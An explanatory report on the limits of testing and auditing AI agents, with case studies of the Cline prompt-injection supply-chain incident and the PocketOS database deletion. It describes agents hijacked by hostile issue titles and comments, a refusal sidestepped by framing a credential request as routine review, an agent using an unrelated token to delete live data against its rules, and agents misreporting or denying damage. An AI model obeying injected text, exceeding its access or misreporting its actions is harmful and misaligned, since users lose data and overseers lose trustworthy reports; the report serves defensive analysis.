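# AI agents in software delivery, trading, medicine and driving: the risks when their behaviour cannot be fully audited

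## What it means to audit an AI agent, and why testing misses rare failures

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model takes a series of actions through ordinary tools, such as a command line, a broker's order system or a pharmacy's prescribing software. The model gets a task and a description of the situation and picks an action. A surrounding program carries out the action and returns the result, and the model picks the next action, until the task ends. A person can approve every action, only the important ones, or none.

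In software companies, agents sort bug reports, write code and run parts of the continuous integration and continuous delivery (CI/CD) pipeline, the automated steps that build, test and release software after each change. In finance, they can choose trades and place the orders. In medicine, AI systems clear scans as normal, check clinicians' decisions and renew prescriptions. AI systems also drive cars on public roads with nobody at the wheel. Some of these systems, such as those that read scans, make one decision at a time rather than a series, but they raise the same problem of predicting what the system will do.

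An audit examines a system, before or after deployment, to establish how it behaves and why. Assurance is the evidence and argument that justify confidence that a system will behave acceptably in a stated use. For software, *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) defines it as justified confidence that a program will do what the responsible people want under real conditions, and stresses that passing a test falls far short of this. A company can have a clean audit and very little assurance if the auditor examined an earlier version of the system, or only the paperwork. Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, compared thirteen frameworks for auditing AI and found that they centred on documents and lacked the continuous monitoring that agents need. Their own alternative did well, but on a benchmark they had designed themselves, so that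 result is less convincing than their criticism of the existing frameworks.

### Why reading the model does not settle its behaviour

An auditor of a conventional program can find the line of code that forbids refunds above $500. An AI model has no such line because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers adjusted during training, and nobody can work out from those numbers what the model will do in every situation.

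The model computes a probability for every possible next fragment of text, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same input can produce different outputs. In a chat, this slightly changes the wording, but in an agent, a different fragment at step three can mean a different command, and every later step then starts from a different state.

The supplier can change the model after the audit, and an agent usually has more than one supplier. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of thirty experts in Valencia. It describes a deployed agent as a base model combined with plug-ins, search tools, stored memory and sub-agents, often from different contributors, and notes that agents behave differently when chained together than on their own.

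So auditors fall back on testing, giving the agent tasks and watching what it does. But a pass on one case proves little about similar cases, a long-standing problem with software. An engineer who has loaded a beam with ten tonnes can trust it with nine. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that software doesn't allow this inference, because its outputs can jump when its inputs barely change, and its failures come from particular, non-obvious combinations of events rather than from too much of some identifiable stress.

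An intermittent failure is one that appears on some runs or inputs and not on others, so that a passed test does not rule it out. It can come from five places:

- Chance in sampling: the same task, run again, draws different outputs, and some draws go wrong.
- A rare input: the agent fails on some unusual case, but the case seldom comes up.
- An attacker's input: someone places text where the model will read it, and the model treats the text as an instruction (prompt injection).
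- Behaviour that differs under test: the model recognises the test as a test (evaluation awareness) and may act differently in real use.
- A change to the model or its tools: the version that passed is no longer the version at work.

More testing helps find some kinds of rare failure far more than others. Running one task fifty times can reveal failures caused by chance in sampling, but not those caused by rare inputs. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports tests of language models on problem templates whose names and numbers vary. Failures were spread roughly evenly across the names, but for certain numerical parameters they were concentrated at a few values. A model looks very reliable to a tester who never tries those values. An attacker can search for a rare input and then use it every time, so its rarity in ordinary use offers no protection. Krentsel and colleagues mention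 that coding agents call for software packages that do not exist, and that attackers register those names in advance to deliver malicious code.

### The arithmetic of a clean test

Let p be the failure rate, the probability that one run, decision or encounter goes wrong in a specified way. A single run then goes right with probability 1 − p. If the runs are independent, N of them all go right with probability (1 − p)^N, and so

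chance of at least one failure in N runs = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

N, the exposure, is the number of runs, decisions, encounters or miles over which failures can occur. It is much smaller in testing than in deployment, which is the main reason testing misses rare failures.

The second formula runs the other way, from a clean test to a statement about p. Suppose n runs produced no failure. The usual convention is to reject any value of p under which so clean a result would have had less than a 5% chance. The borderline value solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3, and for small p the term ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. So

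95% upper bound on p after n failure-free runs ≈ 3/n.

This is a ceiling and not an estimate. The true rate may be far lower, or zero; the test simply cannot tell.

An agent that fails once in 10,000 runs has about a 90% chance (0.9999^1000) of completing 1,000 test runs without a failure. If the team then deploys it for 100,000 runs a day, it will fail about ten times a day, even though nobody was careless. The 1,000 clean runs could support only the conclusion that the failure rate was below 3 in 1,000, which would allow up to 300 failures a day.

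| Failure-free test runs | Chance of so clean a test if p is 1 in 10,000 | 95% upper bound on p | Failures a day still allowed, at 100,000 runs a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 3 in 100 | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 90% | 3 in 1,000 | 300 |
| 10,000 | 37% | 3 in 10,000 | 30 |
| 30,000 | 5% | 1 in 10,000 | 10 |
| 300,000 | practically nil | 1 in 100,000 | 1 |

To support a claim of no more than one failure a day, the team would need 300,000 clean runs, equal to three full days of real traffic, with a person or program checking every result. This is feasible for short questions whose answers a program can mark. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* gives an upper bound of 5.3 failures in a million for templates on which a model never failed, which at 95% confidence corresponds to more than 560,000 clean runs. But if an agent spends an hour on each task, 300,000 runs would take 34 years of machine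 time. A company can spread those runs over many machines, but it can less easily spread the work of judging whether each hour's output was acceptable.

When a test reveals a failure and the team repairs the fault, strictly speaking the count of clean runs starts again, because the repair may have introduced a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini observed that the harm from a bad fix has no upper limit, and that the only apparent way to regain high confidence is to run the software for a long time without trouble. In an agent, the fix is often a reworded instruction or a retrained model, and either can change behaviour in cases very different from the one that prompted it.

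Some recent methods get more information from a given test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast unwanted behaviour across as many as a thousand times more queries than the test contained. Each query has some probability, usually tiny, of producing the behaviour. The largest such probability in a sample grows predictably with the sample's size, so they can extrapolate from the test. The result is still an extrapolation, and a forecast from ordinary queries gives no protection if the real ones come from a different population.

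*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on the probability that an agent's next run will fail in a way nobody has yet seen. It focuses on new failures because developers can repair or plan for those they have already seen. The problem resembles that of a naturalist who has catalogued some animals and wants to know the chance that the next one belongs to a new species. The bound is updated after every run and stays valid even if the developer checks it constantly and stops testing as soon as it seems low enough. An ordinary 95% bound would not stay valid under these conditions. On records of real coding-agent sessions, the new bound was tighter than the standard alternatives. However, a low bound shows only that new failures are rare, and a rare failure can still be disastrous. The bound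 also excludes failures already seen, even if their repairs don't work.

### What the formulas assume

The formulas need independent runs, test cases like real use, and a system that stays the same. Agents strain all of these.

Copies of an agent that run on one model share its weaknesses. A single poisoned web page can make every copy that reads it fail on the same afternoon, so an average of ten failures a day could mean a month with none followed by 300 at once. Tests that repeat a few tasks many times have a similar problem, because runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that a low-cost model handling airline tasks under a written policy succeeded on 29.6% of single trials, but got only 8.0% of the tasks right on all five. If every task had been equally hard and every trial independent, the second figure would have been about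 0.2%. Success therefore depends on both chance and the task, and five runs of one task are a poorer guide to the overall failure rate than one run each of five tasks.

Littlewood and Strigini insisted that a product's reliability depends on the environment it is used in, so test cases need to resemble real use. An operating system can be dependable at one site and troublesome at another, and nobody knew how to calculate its reliability at one site from its reliability at the other. Krentsel and colleagues distinguish two problems with testing, which are that written requirements only approximate what people want and that the test environment only approximates the world. In their example, an agent had to speed up a key-value store, a simple kind of database, and made it six times faster by having it store nothing. The test data followed a pattern, so the program could work out each value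 when asked for it and still pass all the correctness tests. Nobody had written down that a database must store what its users put in it, and the test data happened not to require it. If a model can also recognise when it is being tested, its behaviour on even realistic test cases may not show how it will behave in real use.

Test results can also become outdated when an agent or its environment changes. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a program that runs correctly on a graphics processor until a driver update leaves it short of memory, even though the program has not changed since it passed. Jenkins and colleagues treat as open research questions when one certificate is enough, what evidence should justify recertifying an agent after an update or a new tool, and who may suspend the approval in the meantime. A record of 300,000 runs without a failure covers one model with one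 set of tools, and people have to judge how much of that evidence still applies after an update.

The formulas also work only if testers notice the failures. In the airline tasks, *Reason Less, Verify More* found policy violations that raised no error and left no sign in the record that the run had gone wrong. A tester who counted error messages would have counted none, and 3/n would have given an upper bound on the failure rate that was too low.

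### The case against relying on tests alone

The classic statement of the problem comes from aviation. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a typical requirement for flight control, a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour mission. That implies an average of ten billion hours between failures. Testing one copy until it failed would take about 1.1 million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once until one failed would take 114 years.

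Testing remains impractical even when faults are repaired as they appear. The two NASA engineers used data from an experiment in which removing bugs one after another cut a program's failure rate from 98% of inputs to under 0.1%. Extending the trend, they estimated that reaching the required level would mean removing 23 bugs, and that finding the last would take about 340,000 years of testing.

Butler and Finelli also looked at redundancy, in which separate teams write several versions of a program and the versions vote. If three versions each fail on one input in a million, and fail independently, two of them will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Different programmers make mistakes on the same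 hard cases. No feasible test can show that versions are independent at the level required. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million. A century of testing would most likely show no joint failure, and an engineer who then assumed independence would underestimate the rate of joint failure about 300-fold. The same objection applies to the popular idea of using a second AI model to check the first. Krentsel and colleagues argue that reviewer agents cannot remove the risk if they work from the same incomplete requirements.

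Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion from Bayesian statistics, which treats probability as a degree of belief that evidence revises. If an observer starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for a time t₀ without failure, the probability that it survives a further time t is t₀/(t₀ + t). A program that has run for a thousand hours without failure therefore has an even chance of running for another thousand. For even odds of a billion hours without failure, the observer must first see a billion such hours or have very strong beliefs from another source. Littlewood and Strigini also had data showing diminishing returns from testing. Between the 40th and the 130th failure of a command and control system, total testing time rose almost twelvefold but the estimated time between failures rose less than fourfold, because testers first find the faults that cause failures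 most often.

Few AI agents have to meet an aviation standard, and neither paper shows that testing is useless for modest claims of reliability. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for a system that takes few inputs and that engineers can test much faster than real time: at one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, the testing time they calculate falls from a million years to 16 days. Computing has also become cheaper. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini accepted that very large simulated tests had become feasible, but questioned whether the simulator, and the procedure that marks each result as right or wrong, could be trusted. They also rejected the fixed limits, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, that others had read into their earlier work. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and the money available. The same proportion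 still applies to agents, so supporting a claim of one failure in a million runs takes about three million runs without a failure.

### What can carry part of the burden

Engineers don't rely on tests alone. They also know how earlier products performed, how the new one works, and which safeguards can keep a failure from causing an accident.

Littlewood and Strigini estimated how much confidence a development method's past success can justify. If the method has produced n successful products out of n, an observer who started with no opinion should put the chance that the next one succeeds at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, there is still a one in twelve chance that the eleventh product falls short. This estimate assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and they knew of no way to measure resemblance for software. The assumption looks even weaker for a newly trained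 AI model, which can differ from its predecessor in ways its makers did not choose. Arguments from design can also include mathematical proof. A sound proof can show that a program meets its written requirements in the assumed environment, but as Krentsel and colleagues explain, it cannot show that the requirements or the assumptions were right.

Aircraft software is far more reliable than testing can demonstrate. *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* (Bishop, 2013) calculates how many accidents there would be if it were only as reliable as testing can show. With 100 critical systems per aircraft, each failing catastrophically once in 10,000 hours, there would be about 500,000 fatal accidents a year. The actual number of airliner accidents, from all causes, was around 40.

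His argument rests on two facts that a test result leaves out. Safeguards outside the software stop most dangerous failures from becoming accidents, and engineers remove faults once the faults have shown themselves. Suppose the software contains N dangerous faults, each failure leads to a successful repair with probability p_fix, and each failure causes an accident with probability p_acc. A fault then causes 1/p_fix failures on average before it is gone, and over the whole life of the fleet

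expected accidents ≤ N × p_acc / p_fix.

With one fault, a one in ten chance of repair after each failure and a one in a thousand chance that each failure causes an accident, the formula gives an expected ten failures and 0.01 accidents. This result does not depend on the software's failure rate, provided that the operator grounds the fleet until each repair attempt is over. If the fleet keeps flying during a three-month repair, the figures roughly double. Bishop concedes that regulators do not accept this kind of argument, and that early users could bear a higher risk than later ones.

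Not all of it transfers to AI agents. Nobody can say how many "faults" a model contains, or whether they can be counted at all. Repair requires someone to notice the failure, find its cause and remove it without creating another, and each of those steps is harder with agents. The term p_acc transfers best, because it depends mostly on things outside the model, such as hard limits. A hard limit is a restriction enforced outside the AI model, which holds whatever the model outputs. Examples are a cap on the size of an order, or an access token (a digital key that gives its holder specific rights on a service) that permits reading but not deleting. In the example above, the agent failed ten times a day. If hard limits stop 999 of every 1,000 failures from doing harm, an agent with that failure rate does harm about once in a hundred days.

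A hard limit can prevent a step that someone has thought to forbid, not just make it less likely. *Reason Less, Verify More* places a deterministic gate, a plain program with fixed rules, between the model and its tools. The gate blocks the known forbidden step on every run where it applies, and this doesn't depend on how many runs were tested. It does not stop harmful steps that nobody listed, and someone has to write it correctly and put it in the right place. But it can be small enough to check line by line, which is why Littlewood and Strigini recommended keeping safety functions in separate, simple subsystems. They cite a British nuclear industry guideline that a safety assessment may never assume critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, however well it has tested, so the plant's designers have to get any further safety they need from something other than that software.

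## Cline, February 2026: an issue-sorting agent opens the way to a software release

A CI/CD pipeline usually takes a change to a program through four steps:

1. Change: a programmer proposes an edit. On GitHub, a site where many projects keep their code, the proposal is called a pull request, and other people can review it before merging it into the main copy.
2. Build: a temporary computer called a runner fetches the code and the outside packages it depends on, and assembles the program. To save time, it can take those packages from a cache, a store of files kept from earlier runs.
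3. Test: the runner runs the project's tests and stops if one fails.
4. Release: the runner uses an access token to upload the program to a public registry, such as npm for JavaScript packages. Users download it from there, often automatically.

A configuration file called the workflow sets which events start which jobs. According to Microsoft (2026), a runner may receive the text of bug reports and comments, cloud credentials, and tokens for publishing packages, along with the code. A traditional job runs the same commands every time, whereas an AI agent in the same position reads text, some of it from strangers, and chooses which commands to run.

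Agents now work at several points in the pipeline. They can label and reply to new bug reports ("issues" on GitHub) and review the code in pull requests. When a build fails, products such as Nx Self-Healing CI and Datadog's Bits AI Dev Agent write a fix and propose it as a pull request.

Barnes, Ghaleb and Hassan (2026), in *From Assistance to Agency*, classify these systems by how much they may decide. Older AI tools only predicted or diagnosed failures, and a person or a fixed rule decided what to do. An agent with data-plane authority acts within one run of the pipeline, for instance by writing a patch or rerunning a test. Control-plane authority would let it change the pipeline itself, including the deployment rules and the points where a person must approve. The researchers found no publicly documented system that let an agent do this without human approval, though they relied partly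 on vendors' own documentation. They warn that a company could hand over control through a series of small extensions that each look reasonable.

In the systems they examined, safety came from the permissions and reviews around the agent, and none had a built-in guarantee of good behaviour. The permissions and reviews at Cline failed.

### From a bug report to a release

Cline is an open-source AI coding tool with more than five million installs. On 21 December 2025 its maintainers added an agent to sort incoming issues. The agent ran Anthropic's model Claude through Claude Code Action, the company's add-on for GitHub pipelines. It had little authority by the standards of Barnes and colleagues. According to Cline's own account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), it could read the project's code but not change it, and could write to issues. However, anyone with a GitHub account could trigger it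 by filing an issue, and it could run commands on the runner.

In late December, the security researcher Adnan Khan found that Cline's issue-sorting agent gave strangers a route to its releases (*Clinejection*, adnanthekhan 2026). The title of each issue went straight into the model's instructions, so a stranger could write a title that made the model run commands of their choosing. The runner that sorted issues held no publishing credentials, but it shared a cache with a job that did, which published a preview version every night. If an attacker put altered files in the cache, the nightly job would run them. Its credentials could also publish Cline's ordinary releases, because the registries tie a token to a publisher or a package and don't distinguish between preview and final versions.

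Khan reported this privately on 1 January 2026, through GitHub and by email. He followed up with a Cline developer, the chief executive and the security address, but received only a ticket number. He published his findings on 9 February, and within 30 minutes Cline had removed the agent and begun replacing its credentials.

While replacing credentials, Cline deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. Staff checked a management page that showed no active tokens, but the page did not list the exposed one. On 10 February an anonymous correspondent told Khan that they had working Cline credentials. Khan passed this on to Cline, which replied the next day that it had revoked every old token.

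At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The program was identical to the previous version, but its installer also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent that can run commands and read files. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 a.m., withdrew version 2.3.0 seven minutes later and revoked the right token.

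### How well the figures hold up

The dates and times are well supported. Khan and Rizwan agree on them, and OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), a copy of the public security advisory, gives the same time for the unauthorised release. The package was online for about eight hours, although monitoring by an outside security firm, StepSecurity, flagged it at 11:40 UTC, 14 minutes after it appeared, according to an extract from the firm in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*.

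The number of downloads is less certain. The Hacker News (2026) attributes the figure of roughly 4,000 to StepSecurity, while Khan, Cline and the AI Incident Database give no count. The figure is plausible, because the database cites the security firm Socket's figure of about 90,000 downloads in a normal week, or about 4,300 in eight hours. But automated systems download packages too, so the number of people affected was probably lower.

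Nobody has shown how the thief obtained the token. Khan saw failures in the nightly release job between 31 January and 3 February that looked like cache tampering, perhaps with a tool he had published. He thought the issue-sorting agent was the most obvious way in but said this was unclear. Rizwan explains how the attack could have worked but provides no record of it, and the AI Incident Database says the actor "reportedly" exploited the agent. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) states as fact that the actor exploited the same flaw, which goes further than the evidence. It is well established that the opening existed for 50 days and that the first stage of the attack worked when Khan tried it on a copy of the project.

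The harm was small, mostly because the intruder chose a harmless payload. Cline also deserves some credit for having successfully replaced the tokens for its code-editor extension on 9 February. Snyk, which has a security partnership with Cline, points out that a malicious update to that extension could have run on the machine of every developer who had automatic updates on, with access to their passwords and source code. Cline later checked every release since 21 December against its source code and build records and found no other unauthorised version.

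### What an audit of the model would have shown

Suppose an auditor had given the agent 10,000 genuine bug reports and it had handled all of them properly. By the 3/n rule, its failure rate on reports like those would be below 3 in 10,000. Even if accurate, that figure would not have protected Cline, because the test included no hostile titles. When Khan tried one, the model obeyed it in every attempt, though he doesn't say how many attempts he made.

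An auditor who thought to try hostile text would have found this quickly. But once the developer has trained the model to refuse that text, passing a second test shows only that the model resists the attacks the auditor tried. Microsoft's researchers expected Claude to refuse a direct request to reveal a credential, so they presented the request as a routine review, which worked. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* cites an analysis of 78 studies in which every coding agent tested was vulnerable to prompt injection, and attacks that adapted to the defences succeeded more than 85% of the time.

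Even a perfect account of the model would not have covered the cache or the tokens. The route to a release depended on Cline's settings, Anthropic's add-on, GitHub's cache and the registries' rules on credentials. No single company was responsible for all four, and they changed independently. In November 2025, a month before Cline added its agent, GitHub changed how it clears full caches, which made this kind of tampering much quicker. Ordinary monitoring would also have helped little. Barnes and colleagues note that the usual pipeline measures, such as build time and failure rate, do not record whether an agent kept within its limits.

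An audit of the pipeline, however, could have found the problem, and Khan in effect carried one out. He needed only public configuration files and found the problem within about ten days of the agent's arrival. Microsoft's researchers had a similar experience with Claude Code Action. They first had an AI model probe it from the outside for an hour, which produced nothing useful. They then gave the model the add-on's source code, directed its search themselves, and found a way to extract credentials.

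### Was it a configuration fault?

There is a strong case that the AI had little to do with the incident and that Cline set up its pipeline badly. By default, Claude Code Action ignores people who lack permission to change the project. Cline switched that protection off, although Anthropic's documentation labelled the option risky and reserved it for workflows with "extremely limited permissions". The agent did not need the ability to run arbitrary commands to sort bug reports. Another security firm, Aikido, had already described this pattern publicly. Attackers can also exploit a badly configured pipeline without an AI agent. In December 2024, according to Snyk, attackers used a misconfigured workflow to publish malicious versions of the Ultralytics AI package.

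Cline's mistake was a common one, and Anthropic had made it too. In *Poisoning Claude Code*, RyotaK (2026) found the same risky setting in Anthropic's own repositories and in its official example of an issue-sorting workflow, which many projects had copied. He also argued that the limited use the documentation recommended was unsafe. Permission to write to issues lets an attacker alter or delete other people's issues. The add-on also published a summary of each run by default, and a hijacked agent could reveal a key in it.

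RyotaK also found a flaw that did not depend on the risky setting. The add-on's permission check let through any GitHub app, including one registered by an attacker. Because Anthropic ran a similar workflow on the add-on's own code, an attacker could have altered the add-on and reached every project that used it. He reported this on 12 January, and Anthropic fixed it in four days.

It is not always obvious which faults are the user's. In February the security company Tenable reported that the add-on could load a settings file supplied by an attacker and run commands from it. Tenable's *Anthropic Claude Code Action Runner Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) records that an automated reviewer on the reporting platform dismissed this as a configuration issue. After Tenable objected, Anthropic reopened the report the same day and released a fix in March.

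Cline's configuration was at fault, but it was dangerous because of how the model works. A simple program that sorted issues by keyword could have had the same permissions and cache without letting a stranger choose its commands through an issue title. Rizwan accepts this, writing that Cline's arrangement was "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

### Which of Cline's fixes were hard limits

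Removing the agent was the most complete fix, since a hostile title then had no agent to manipulate, but it also ended the service the agent provided. Taking the cache out of every job that handles publishing credentials was a narrower fix that would have blocked the route from the agent to the releases whatever the model did, though builds would have been slower.

Revoking a token is also a hard limit, but only if someone revokes the right one. Cline now tests whether a revoked credential still works instead of relying on the management page.

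Cline also stopped using long-lived npm tokens. Its release job now proves its identity to npm to get a short-lived credential, which a thief would have little time to use. An attacker already running code inside the release job could still use it immediately, so the new credentials don't make it safe to bring the cache back. Each version now also carries a cryptographic record linking it to a particular run and state of the source code.

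Cline told Khan that it had required a maintainer's approval for production releases, and that this had reduced its exposure. The requirement made no difference on 17 February, because the approval step was part of Cline's pipeline and anyone with the token could publish to npm without using the pipeline.

Approval works better when nothing can bypass it. Microsoft describes an attacker who tested an injection on a copy of a large documentation project, where an AI bot could search files and propose changes. The bot proposed a change containing malicious code, as instructed, but a person or an automatic rule still had to merge it before it could reach readers.

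### Similar weaknesses at other vendors

Researchers confirmed the same kind of weakness in several other pipeline agents in 2026. In April, Aonan Guan, working with two researchers from Johns Hopkins University, disclosed that comments and titles on GitHub could hijack agents from three companies. One of these agents, Claude Code Security Review, checks code for security flaws. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, Anthropic, Google and GitHub confirmed the findings.

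The companies paid Guan, but The Next Web reported that none of them had published an advisory or assigned a CVE, the public identifier that scanning software uses to recognise a vulnerable version. A team still running an old version would have had no warning. Anthropic had received its report in October 2025 and rated the flaw critical.

In August the security firm Novee presented attacks on Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex at the Black Hat conference. Underhill (2026) reports in *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* that Novee found the flaws in the vendors' own repositories, which ran default configurations, so it is hard to blame the whole problem on careless customers. Google gave its flaw the maximum severity score of 10, and Anthropic assigned a CVE this time.

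| Agent | Source | What the vendor changed | Is the change a hard limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Action | RyotaK | Barred GitHub apps from starting the agent by default; switched off the public run summary; ignored issues edited after the agent starts | Yes, for these routes |
| Claude Code Action | Microsoft | Blocked the file-reading tool from system files that can contain keys | Yes, for those files |
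| Claude Code Security Review | SecurityWeek | Removed one tool | Yes, for that tool |
| Gemini CLI Action, April | SecurityWeek | Added warnings to the model's instructions | No |
| GitHub Copilot Agent | SecurityWeek | Classed the problem as a known limitation of the design | No change reported |
| Gemini CLI, August | Underhill | Changed what the program trusts when it runs without a person present | Probably |
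| Codex | Underhill | Separated the stages of its own workflow; documented a shared instruction file as untrusted | Only in OpenAI's own repository |

Most of these changes close only the particular route that a researcher demonstrated. Guan said that his attack on Anthropic's reviewer would still work in principle with different wording, because the agent kept more tools than a code review needs. RyotaK went through several rounds of fixes and new bypasses with Anthropic between February and April, and has reported around 50 ways to bypass Claude Code's permission system. Demonstrations by people who look for flaws professionally don't show how often attackers succeed, but attackers are trying. Microsoft saw injection attempts in public projects that used agents from several vendors, and RyotaK writes that attackers had exploited variants of the risky setting before he published.

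Microsoft recommends a broader restriction, the "Agents Rule of Two", which allows a workflow at most two of three things: text from untrusted people, access to secrets or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or send information out. Cline's agent had all three, since its runner held an Anthropic key. But someone applying the rule only to that workflow could have removed the key and still missed the publishing tokens, which belonged to a different job and were reachable only through the cache. The rule also addresses attackers, not accidents like the one at PocketOS in April 2026, when a coding agent deleted a live database.

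## PocketOS, April 2026: a coding agent deletes a live database

PocketOS is a small company whose software runs reservations, payments and customer records for car rental businesses. On 24 April 2026, with no attacker involved, its coding agent deleted its live database while working on something else.

The fullest account is Jer Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which the company's founder posted on X the next day. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It had a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the service that programmers use for testing. Railway, a cloud company, hosted PocketOS's systems. Crane gives this sequence:

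1. The agent found that its credentials did not match and set out to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage on Railway.
2. It looked for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains.
3. It sent Railway a single request to delete the volume, which held the live database. Railway's system accepted the token and asked for no confirmation.

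The deletion took nine seconds. Railway kept a volume's backups on the volume itself, so the deletion erased them too. The newest backup PocketOS could still access was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from card payments, calendars and emails.

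### What PocketOS got back

PocketOS probably recovered everything, although many accounts say otherwise. On 27 April Crane posted that Railway's chief executive had told him the data was safe. Two days later Abdelwahab wrote in Railway's own statement, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the customer was "back up with all their data". Tom's Hardware's follow-up to its earlier report, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), described the recovery as "apparently in full". Crane had just contacted lawyers, so he had no reason to flatter Railway, but only Railway says outright that the recovery was complete.

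Other accounts rely on Crane's first post. Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, treats the three months of data as permanently lost, and Techzine also reports an incomplete recovery. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), reports a "30-hour outage" and significant data loss. But the 30 hours in Crane's post was how long he had waited for Railway to say whether it could recover anything. By then his customers were already working from the old backup, and the recent data came back about three days after the deletion.

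### How a guess became irreversible

According to the agent's later explanation, it assumed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging. The assumption was plausible, because a staging environment is meant to be separate from the live one. Three features of the system made the mistake disastrous.

The token worked across the whole account. Crane complained that Railway offered no way to restrict a token's permissions. Abdelwahab replied that customers could limit a token to a workspace, project or environment, but conceded that the token creation page did not make this option obvious. These limits mostly restrict where a token works, and Crane needed one that could only manage domains. A token limited to the live environment might still have been able to delete the live volume.

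The deletion also took effect immediately. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's web dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but a request sent directly to Railway's programming interface (API) had no such delay. Finally, the ordinary backups were deleted along with the volume. The data survived only in another set of backups, which Railway keeps offsite in case of hardware failure or a disaster at a data centre.

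Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to requests like the agent's, and it now also delays deleting backups. The delay sets a hard limit on how quickly data can disappear, but someone still has to notice the deletion within two days to stop it.

### Why the written rules did not stop it

The agent had instructions against this sort of behaviour. Cursor's standing instructions barred the model from running destructive or irreversible git commands (git tracks versions of code) unless the user asked for them. Crane says PocketOS had added its own safety rules for the project.

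Such rules are only text that the model reads, so they make some actions less likely but cannot block any. The git rule did not mention storage volumes, so it could have helped only if the model had applied it to a different kind of command. A fixed rule enforced outside the model could have blocked every volume deletion.

Cursor's documentation also described guardrails that could stop commands capable of destroying live systems. Crane presents the deletion as proof that these guardrails failed, but it is unclear from his post whether PocketOS had them switched on.

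Something similar had happened in July 2025 at Replit, a company that offers an AI agent for building applications. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) recounts how the founder of SaaStr, a business software community, declared a code freeze, and the agent deleted his application's live database anyway. The agent then told him that restoring the data was impossible, but Replit's ordinary rollback feature restored it. In both cases a written instruction did not stop the agent, and the data survived because of something the agent could not access.

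### The agent's "confession"

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It replied that it had guessed instead of checking, taken a destructive step nobody requested and not read Railway's documentation. "I violated every principle I was given," it wrote. Crane published the reply as a written confession, and it became the most quoted part of the story.

The agent's confession is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. The model produced it as it produces any text, by continuing the text it was given: the rules, the commands, their results and a question from a user who had just lost his database. An apology that goes through the rules one by one is a likely continuation of that text, whatever caused the deletion. Another model that had deleted nothing could have written much the same confession from the same transcript.

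The agent's claim that it guessed could fit several explanations. The model may have treated the volume as part of staging, or it may never have distinguished staging from live storage. Training may also have favoured removing an obstacle over stopping to ask. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to rerun the situation many times, changing one thing at a time, such as the volume's label or the wording of the rules. Neither Crane nor Railway reports doing this, and Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

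Some of the agent's confession can be checked. Railway's statement quotes the same deletion request, and Crane found the quoted rule consistent with Cursor's published instructions. But the confession adds no evidence on these points beyond those records. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* sensibly advised readers to treat the details with caution, because some of them came from the chatbot.

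Agents are not fully reliable even on the easier question of what they changed. In experiments by Kaya and colleagues, AI agents caused damage in 739 trials. In 123 of these, the agent never wrote a final report, usually because it ran out of turns. Of the 616 final reports, at least 26 missed or denied the change. The researchers recommend comparing the database before and after the event instead of relying on the agent's report.

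### Was the model or the system at fault?

Crane blamed Cursor and Railway. When critics said he was blaming everyone except his own company, he accepted that keeping a live key on a computer had been PocketOS's mistake. But PC Gamer reported that he compared the missing safeguards to airbags a driver has paid for that turn out not to exist.

There is an obvious case against the model. Nobody had asked it to delete anything or look for another token, and Crane was paying for what he called the industry's most capable model. If the model is the main problem, fixing Railway's API will prevent such deletions only at Railway. Similar ones should occur on other platforms and become rarer as developers train models to stop and ask.

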